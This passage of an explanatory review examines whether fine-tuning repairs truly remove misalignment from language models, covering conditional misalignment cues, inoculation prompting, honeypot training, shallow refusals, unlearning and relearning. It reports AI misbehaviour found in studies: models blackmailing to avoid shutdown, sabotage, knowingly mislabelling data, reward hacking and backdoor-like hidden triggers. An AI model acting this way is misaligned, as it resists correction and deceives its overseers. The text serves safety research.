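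*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also raises doubts about fast repairs. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and it stayed well behaved even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and training on risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. GPT-4o's recovery may have had a different explanation, but anyone who measures a repair needs to check for differences like this between the good and bad examples.

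### Bad examples first, good examples afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a repaired model would still behave well when a prompt resembled the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The users' messages came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers.

The team asked each repaired model the eight standard questions 100 times, with and without a cue. The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. It looked a little like the programming tasks in the bad data but contained no harmful request.

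After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt included the cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for a GPT-4o without the bad training. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains something that recalls the bad training data.

The remaining rate was small compared with the original experiment, where hints of programming had raised GPT-4o's rate to 65% before any repair. The cues may not have been identical, but the drop is so large that the good examples must have removed most of the fault, including most of what a cue could bring out, rather than just confining it to certain contexts.

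The exact size of the remaining effect is uncertain. The team trained three models for each amount of good data, so the 0.41% rate with the cue comes from at most 2,400 answers, which would mean about ten bad ones. The paper describes this rate as ten times the rate without the cue, but it also gives the rate without the cue as 0.1%, which would make the difference about fourfold. With so few bad answers, neither ratio is reliable.

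The pattern is better established than the number. It also appeared in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model that the team trained on up to about 43,000 good examples. It appeared again with other hints of programming, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, and with a different set of good examples.

A remnant like this matters more when people use the model in settings where the cue is common. A coding agent would encounter it in nearly every task, while a chat about films might never include it.

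Better-chosen repair examples might leave less misalignment behind. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat until 28.5% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. He then tried to repair it with 1,712 further examples. Ordinary chat lowered the rate to 14.9%, but correct medical answers lowered it to 2.4%. The correct answers worked almost equally well whether they addressed the original questions or new medical ones. Dubiński's team had used general chat, so a repair with secure code might have worked better. However, Epifano did not test any cues, and he leaves open whether his repair removed the fault or only suppressed it.

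### Good and bad examples in the same run

The gap was far larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code and the good chat in a single round of fine-tuning. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but adding the Python cue raised that to 22.3%. The rates for GPT-4.1 were higher, at no more than 2.1% without the cue and 31.2% with it.

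Changing the proportions made little difference to GPT-4o. When 90% of the data was insecure code, its rate was still below 0.4% without the cue and rose only to 25.0% with it. A small share of good chat was therefore enough to make the model look sound on standard questions, but a much larger share did little to improve its behavior when the cue was present.

The team found the same thing with recipes. They fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as hemlock, and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The fishing cue would be hard to guess without knowing what was in the training data.

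*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains the pattern as a false association. Suppose a model trains on bad security advice mixed with good answers about everything else. In this data, every mention of computer security is followed by bad advice. It is simpler for the model to learn to behave badly whenever security comes up than to learn to give bad advice only when someone asks for security advice, and none of the good examples contradict the simpler rule.

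The effect also appeared in a smaller Qwen model trained on bad security, legal and medical advice. Adding one ordinary good example for every five bad ones cut misaligned answers to standard questions from over 34% to under 6%. But the misaligned answers came back when each question followed a sentence about the user's situation. For example, a user might mention changing some passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck.

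To break the association, Mai and Kaczér used a method they call ContextLift. They took sentences like these from the bad training data and attached them to half of the good examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. In one of the resulting examples, a user worries about security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from the film *Frozen*. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the question came with a cue.

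| Training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Bad advice and ordinary good examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Bad advice and ContextLift examples | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating the good examples alone did not help, so the added sentences must have made the difference. Even sentences from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the benefit, which is encouraging for a developer who doesn't know exactly which data was bad.

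But ContextLift stopped the fault from spreading without removing it. When users asked for security, legal or medical advice, more than 90% of answers were still misaligned, because the bad examples were still in the training data. The researchers used the method during the original fine-tuning, so it may work differently as a later repair. Their results also do not confirm every detail of the earlier work, since insecure code had little effect on this Qwen model, with or without a cue.

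### Telling a model that bad behaviour is allowed

Developers can also try to stop a fault from spreading by changing the training prompts, a method called inoculation prompting. Suppose an RL environment rewards cheating. If the prompt says that cheating is acceptable in this task, a model that cheats is doing something permitted, so it might not learn to misbehave elsewhere. The developer leaves this sentence out of the prompt when people use the model.

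It has worked well in some realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% this way in its own RL and began using the method to train Claude. In the reward-hacking experiments of *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models given such prompts scored much like models that never learned to cheat.

However, Dubiński's team found that the permission can become a cue for misaligned answers. They again tested training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which had seemed harmless in the original study. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

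In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Without a system prompt, the resulting model mostly behaved well. But some harmless system prompts brought the misbehaviour back, including one that told the model to be truth-seeking. The same prompts did not make an ordinary GPT-4.1 misbehave.

In the most extreme result, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Adolf Hitler from training data that included 90 questions in an unusual format, with answers that matched Hitler's life. Asked its name in that format, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten attempts, this largely suppressed the claim when the system prompt was absent. When they put the prompt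 back, the models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, so for this behaviour it made the treated models worse than the untreated ones. Telling a model *never* to adopt an unexpected character could also trigger the claim. A differently worded inoculation prompt left a narrower set of triggers, so the results depend heavily on the details.

In realistic RL, a model learns from its own attempts and often writes a chain of thought, and both features seem to help. The team imitated both with models trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With the original training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including reasoning in the training answers reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These effects may partly explain why Anthropic's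 results were better, but neither change removed the problem.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar weakness in a related method, which marks unsafe training data with an invented word. Every cue the researchers tried increased misbehaviour, and prompts that said the opposite of the training prompt often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived suppressed behaviour most strongly when they produced activations close to those produced by the training prompt. Similarity in activations predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording, which suggests a way to look for such cues.

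### From small experiments to real training runs

Mixing good and bad data is closer to how real models typically acquire flaws. A few faulty environments or corrupt documents usually enter a training run along with a large amount of good data, which may keep standard tests from detecting the flaw even before anyone attempts a repair.

Training on bad data first and good data afterwards is closer to what a developer does after finding the flaw. But in that experiment the repair began with a model that misbehaved openly. A real repair would often begin with a model like those in the mixed experiments, which already answer ordinary questions well. Further training on ordinary chat might change such a model very little, because it would seldom misbehave there. The low remaining rate of 0.41% could therefore make repairs look more effective than they would be after a real training run.

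The experiments also exaggerate some dangers. They used brief fine-tuning on artificial data in which every bad example was bad in the same way. Real training data is more varied, so there may be no single cue for the model to associate with the bad behavior. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics strengthened the data's effect in the model it studied.

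Dubiński's team did not test RL, but they cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of models that had learned to reward hack. After chat-based safety training, those models behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when they worked as agents. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues had shown with their "sleeper agents" that bad behaviour tied to a deliberately planted trigger could survive several kinds of safety training, whereas conditional misalignment can arise without anyone planting one.

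In a position paper on misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that unclear concepts and weak experimental designs can lead people to read too much into a model's behaviour. They want stronger evidence before anyone uses such studies to make decisions about deployment or regulation. This is a fair warning against assuming that every repaired model hides a serious fault, and it applies equally to a developer that treats good answers to eight standard questions as proof that a model has been fixed.

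Stopping training before the fault develops may be easier than removing it later. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that led to broad misalignment, a checkpoint from before the change had at least 90% of the skill and no measurable misalignment. This supports rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, but a rollback can also leave some of the fault behind. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the early checkpoints behaved much like the fully trained model.

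A developer that relies on later training to clear a model should therefore test it on its usual prompts and on prompts that resemble the flawed data. A developer that has found the flaw can take the second kind from the data itself. Outside testers who have never seen the data would have to guess, and few would think to include a detail such as a fishing trip.

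## Which fixes carry over to situations they were not trained on?

If a developer can't find any flawed data, it can't write test prompts that resemble it. Anthropic was in roughly that position in 2025, after learning that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this and which fixes also worked in situations the training had not covered.

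The blackmail happened in simulations. In one, a model instructed to serve American interests read a company's emails and learned that an employee named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work.

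### A fault without a faulty reward

Anthropic considered three explanations for this kind of behaviour. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The model might have picked it up from training meant to build other skills. Or the behaviour might have come from pretraining, and the safety training had covered too few situations to replace it.

The company mostly blames the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so it learned how to answer a person but not how to act when it controlled an email account. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the simulation as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way an AI in science fiction might. In a related simulation about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the story was named Claude than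 when it had another name. That fits the explanation, because safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, not how AIs behave in general.

Anthropic also ran a small version of its safety training, and misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. Misbehaviour should have risen if the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, so this is good evidence against the first explanation. It is not good evidence against the second, because the run used mostly safety data and does not show what training on coding and other skills might do. Anthropic's later experiment with 80 exploitable environments showed that such training can make a model attack simulated computer systems.

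If Anthropic is right that a model can blackmail people because of what its training left out, a developer could follow every law and company rule, use only sound graders, and still produce such a model. An auditor looking for corrupt data or broken rewards would find none. A rollback wouldn't help, since the earlier checkpoints would have the same behavior. The courts' tests for attenuation start from an illegal act, but in this case there may be no wrongful act.

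### Training on situations like the test

Anthropic first used Claude to write tens of thousands of honeypots, which are staged situations where the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. It fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not acted unethically. It then tested the model on three other honeypots, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed the right choice in a very similar situation.

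The company then changed how it generated the examples. It added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed them before training. The model still turned down the unethical option in every example, but it more often discussed its values and explained why. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

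Anthropic reports that training on honeypots did not improve the model's results on a held-out test, meaning one unlike anything used to train or repair the model. In this automated test, an AI looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The results did not improve even though the larger set had almost completely repaired the model as judged by the honeypots alone. So the training had lowered the score on Anthropic's blackmail test without making the model much better behaved in general, and had also made that test less useful for checking the model's general behaviour.

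Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on the artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which had no such training. This comparison is less reliable than the experiments because the models also differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the experimental results.

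Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence of a general repair in Haiku 4.5, because the company also trained that model on honeypots, but it is stronger evidence for the later models. However, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) searched for failures in new simulations and found that several of those later models sometimes knowingly mislabeled data or interfered with a project without permission.

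Kutasov and colleagues distinguish between fixing a symptom and fixing the underlying problem. They think it is sensible to train directly against a narrow fault, such as a single trick for getting around a model's rules. If the trick is the whole problem, removing it fixes the problem completely. But they consider blackmail a sign of a much broader failure, which training on honeypots would probably leave in place.

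### Advice for people with ethical problems

Anthropic's most efficient repair used training examples quite different from the honeypots in the test, where the AI itself faces a dilemma and must act. In these examples, which Anthropic calls "difficult advice", the dilemma is the user's. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests faster ways to get approval, but says that the specialist's colleagues and perhaps regulators should set the limit.

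Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot-like examples. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of the automated assessment. A model that had only learned to recognise honeypots would not have improved on that assessment, so the advice probably taught it something more general.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the subject. Claude reread each draft answer alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Training on the unrevised advice only lowered Sonnet 4's misbehaviour rate from 22% to 19%, while the full method lowered it to about 1%.

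Examples containing better reasoning produced better behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the reasons for good conduct, but the experiments don't show this, because the revised answers may also have differed in other ways. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand why several of its methods work.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found similar carry-over with a different method. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they added to ordinary RL a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 evaluations, the resulting model did better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing power. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. The researchers were not repairing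 a known fault, so this shows that good behaviour can spread but doesn't establish that it will displace a particular bad habit.

Safe behaviour may also spread less easily than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained AI systems, including a language model doing customer-management tasks, to copy either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. The researchers attribute this to the complicated ways in which the safe way to do something depends on the task. For example, asking for confirmation is sensible before deleting files but could be dangerous when someone needs a fire engine. More training on the same few tasks may not teach a model to tell such cases apart.

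### Documents and stories about good conduct

If the fault came from pretraining, a developer might try to repair it with more pretraining-style text. Anthropic trained models on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, such as articles and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. A large collection that emphasized stories had the largest effect, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

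The 65% can't be compared with the 22% in the earlier experiments because it covers only blackmail, and these models started from a pretrained model and had only a little chat training afterwards. The remaining 19% blackmail rate would still be far too high for release. Anthropic found that blackmail kept falling as it added documents, and it combines this method with better examples and more varied RL environments.

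Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorise it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Anthropic found the same difference in Opus 4.5. A model can therefore describe how Claude should behave without fully applying that description to itself.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, also found signs that earlier behavior persists after newer training. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The researchers trained six small open models this way and found that when the models still gave unsafe answers, their internal activations were closer to those of the model before the safety training. They then generated eight answers to each harmful request and chose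 the one whose activations were least like the earlier model's. This cut the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing an answer at random made almost no difference.

These results support Anthropic's idea that a model falls back on earlier habits, but not that the habits came from pretraining. Before the experiment began, the models had been through instruction training, which could have caused some of the unsafe behaviour.

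### Whether a repair survives more training

Developers often keep training a model after repairing it. Anthropic tested whether the benefit of training on its constitution documents would last through further training. It prepared four versions of a small model, three of which had trained on the documents, and then gave all four the same RL. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout, on both the honeypots and the broader assessment.

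But the RL environments in this test rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment shows only that the repair survived more safety training. It might not survive months of RL on coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had devised repairs for ten kinds of misbehaviour that also worked on withheld tests and on larger models, but it had not tested whether those repairs would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

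OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to that test. It builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained models from scratch and found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced bad choices on multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of those documents and a second on documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy got neither. All three then had fine-tuning and RL on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

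The copies still differed in the expected order on questions close to the documents, but their average scores were about the same on tests where the models worked as agents. The blackmail test was partly an exception. The copy trained on good AIs did better than the one trained on bad AIs, but both did better than the copy trained on neither, so even stories about bad AIs seemed to help. Anthropic's first experiment with stories compared models trained with and without them, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the AIs being good and how much from reading about AI conduct at all. OpenAI also said that such documents might make a model better at recognising tests.

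In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later examples could override what a model had learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter for sharing the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 sample decisions in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

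The researchers then replaced 164 of the sample decisions, or 2%, with ones that chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. This result is less strange than it seems, because those 164 were the only sample decisions that showed what to do in a conflict, and they all favored the cheapest crew. It is still a warning, since a few faulty environments in a real training run could similarly be the only ones where honest work does not get a high score.

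The documents also did little for rules that the sample decisions never showed. Training on the charter raised the share of correct decisions under two such rules from 19% to 53%. Anthropic's stories had reduced blackmail without mentioning it, but a model might infer from a generally decent character that it should not blackmail anyone, whereas it could hardly infer the particular rules of an imaginary charter. The experiment used a simple task and usually one training run per condition, and the researchers expect AI companies to have better methods.

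The most encouraging evidence about durability comes from Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. He trained four small open models to use tools safely, for example by asking a user to confirm a missing drug dose instead of guessing it. He then trained them to be as helpful as possible, using a measure that ignored safety. To find out how much of the first training survived, he compared the safety scores of three versions of each model:

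persistence = (safety then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only)

A value of 1 means the later training did no damage, and 0 means it left the model no safer than if the safety training had never happened. Suppose the safety-only version scores 2.5, the helpfulness-only version 1.5 and the version with both 2.34. The persistence is then (2.34 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 84%, which is also the average Plaut found.

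When Plaut reversed the order and trained for helpfulness first, the safety training then removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness. This suggests that earlier training doesn't always last, but Plaut could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. He also used only one benchmark and no RL on checkable tasks. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studied that kind of RL and found that it could improve a model's reasoning without weakening its safeguards.

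These studies differ too much to give a single rate at which repairs wear off. Plaut's models had practised safe behaviour on the same kind of task as the test, while OpenAI's had only read about good conduct before their RL. The effects of direct practice may last longer, and later training probably weakens a repair most when it rewards the opposite behaviour. A developer can't assume that either holds for its own model, so it should repeat its tests after the last stage of training, not just after the repair.

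Those tests need to make the model act. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the model that had stopped following the charter still knew the charter's rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as the model that followed them. A developer that only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

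## What stays in the weights after a fix, and does starting again do better?

Two models can behave alike on every test a developer runs and still differ in their weights. This difference matters if the developer trains the models further or publishes them, because a fault that a fix only hid may return. Researchers look for hidden faults by examining what fine-tuning changed inside a model, or by training the model a little more and measuring what comes back.

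### A thin layer over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in models small enough to examine in detail. They taught models to count particular letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one. Some models seem to have done this. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 of the network's neurons, such a model got better at counting *a*s again and worse at its new task. They used the term "wrapper" for the part that fine-tuning had added.

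The researchers also trained models to write simple children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories still had a twist, the same share as for a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. But after 30 steps of training both models to write twists, 56% of the first model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the second's. The 12% scores alone could not have shown that the first model had kept the ability to write twists.

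These models were tiny, and fine-tuning altered more of the original ability when the researchers changed the weights more at each step. Companies now train their models far more after pretraining than these researchers did, so their fixes may alter more of what a model first learned.

### Safety in the first few words

Safety training can also be shallow, mainly changing how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested small open models on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. But when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, only 2.1% of its answers were harmful. A developer could therefore get most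 of the benefit of safety training just by teaching a model to open its replies differently.

To test whether real safety training worked this way, the researchers compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to each token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer. Fine-tuning had an even larger effect, with six steps of training on 100 harmful examples raising Llama 2's rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

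The usual training methods help explain this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then switch to a refusal. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal never starts a harmful answer, so a grader never penalises it for continuing one. Qi and colleagues made safety training reach further into an answer by adding examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview by starting some practice tasks partway through a misdeed.

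More recent work supports the finding but suggests that better training can fix the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each point in a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, training in stages suppressed it 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, on average across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still detect harm well into a reply, even when they don't stop. Partway through harmful replies, the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the model's activations there. Those activations distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the reply had gone, so the weakness was in turning detection into a refusal.

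### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why safety training wears off so easily. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data. Since its capacity is limited, it gives priority to the largest dataset, which is the pretraining text. From this they derive a rule for what happens when a small amount of new training disturbs the model:

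size of a dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ the same value for every dataset

The loss of fit is how far the model's probabilities move away from those in the dataset. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the safety data, the new training would damage the model's fit to the safety data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The researchers tested the idea by training small models on up to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples behaved better at first, but then deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this theory to individual training examples.

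However, the unsafe examples in this experiment taught the opposite of the safe ones. Plaut's models kept most of their safety gains when later training rewarded only helpfulness. The theory also depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the researchers acknowledge needs checking.

If the theory is roughly right, a fault that a model learned from a small batch of fine-tuning data should be easy to displace, just as a safety lesson is, because both have little data behind them. A fault from pretraining would be much harder to remove.

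### Training a model to see what comes back

A relearning test looks for a hidden ability by giving the repaired model a little training. If the ability returns much faster than a model without it could learn it, the repair hid the ability but did not erase it.

Researchers have mostly used these tests on machine unlearning. One difficulty is that the extra training may teach the model the missing facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn a whole set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any improvement on that fifth had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

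They also set a strict standard for removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has truly removed that fact, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been if the answer were 1949. To estimate how far a method fell short, they calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

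After each of three unlearning methods was applied to Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88%, so most of that knowledge had remained in the weights.

The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. The researchers taught it invented people's birth years and then tried to remove that knowledge. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years could guess up to 31.2% of them after the same retraining, so there may have been little left to recover. The result comes from only one dataset, but it fits the idea that recently learned material is easier to remove.

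Unlearning methods have improved since then, but none of the following results shows complete removal. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), an older method cut Qwen3-8B's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%. Within 25 training steps, the model regained about 85% of the loss and scored 61.0%. With the paper's own method, the score after 100 steps was 58.4%, which the researchers call substantially suppressed but is only about six points below the original. The method introduced in *BLADE* (2026) had the best overall score among eight methods on one benchmark before any relearning, but its effect also weakened when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material. On Deeb and Roger's test, the technique in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) left less knowledge to recover than an otherwise similar method that had lowered accuracy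 by the same amount.

Whether retraining restores removed knowledge also depends on the data used. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related examples fully restored the lost knowledge and unrelated examples did not, although training on biology also brought back knowledge of hacking. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless data containing none of the forgotten content could still restore it, and that similar sentence structure was an important cause. A developer might therefore accidentally undo its own fix through later training.

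A developer that controls the weights can repeat the repair. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested several methods and found that none withstood fine-tuning. But saving the change that unlearning had made to the weights, then adding it again after fine-tuning, restored some of the effect with little computation. This doesn't help once a developer has published the weights, because other people can fine-tune the model without reapplying the repair.

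### Why a disposition is harder to test

Almost any capable model can learn to cheat or lie because it already knows how people do these things, whereas it can only guess a birth year it never learned. GPT-4o, for instance, became broadly misaligned only after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code. So if a repaired model starts cheating again after training on some bad examples, that alone is little evidence that the fault stayed in its weights. The developer also needs to give the same examples to a similar model that never had the fault and see whether the repaired model changes faster.

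Deeb and Roger divided facts into independent parts and held one back, which is also hard to do with a disposition. They point out the same problem with skills such as coding, where practice on one task helps with the next. Training a model to cheat in one environment could teach it to cheat in others, even if it had no hidden tendency to cheat.

How much a fast return matters also depends on how the model will be used. A model that cheats only after someone trains it to cheat may still be safe for customers who can't change its weights. A fast return is more worrying if the developer plans to publish the model or continue its RL in environments that could reward cheating.

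### Filtering the data and training again

Repairs often leave some of the unwanted material in a model, so a developer might prefer a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data and others on data with text related to biological weapons filtered out.

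The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". More than 90% of documents weren't flagged and needed no further checks. A small classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

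The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had lasted at most a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

But the low cost applies only to a developer that filters before it trains. A developer that finds a flaw in a finished model would have to pay to repeat pretraining and every later stage. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well.

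Filtering seems less useful against bad tendencies. Other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data, and some of their models were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model may also need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If so, filtering would work better against a planted poison recipe than against sycophancy.

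### Teaching a new model to copy the old one

A developer has to examine all of the pretraining data to filter it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve a flawed model's good behaviour in new weights through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities.

They first showed why copying good behaviour into the old weights is not enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone to represent perfect removal of Korean, which stood in for an unwanted ability. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the English-only model almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.

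When the researchers then trained the students on Korean, the student with the old weights learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

This shows a gap in Utsunomiya and colleagues' equation for a perfect repair. The first student nearly satisfied the equation on the data the researchers used, because its outputs were almost the same as those of a model without the unwanted training. Yet that training still affected how the student would respond to further training. The equation describes only what a repaired model does now, and a developer that intends to train the model again also needs to know how it will respond.

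A real developer won't have a perfect teacher, because a developer with a clean model wouldn't need the repair. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the ability in the flawed model, then distilled that model into a student that started from random weights. Restoring the ability through retraining was much harder in the student than in the unlearned teacher, and in some cases almost as hard as in a model trained on filtered data.

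Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

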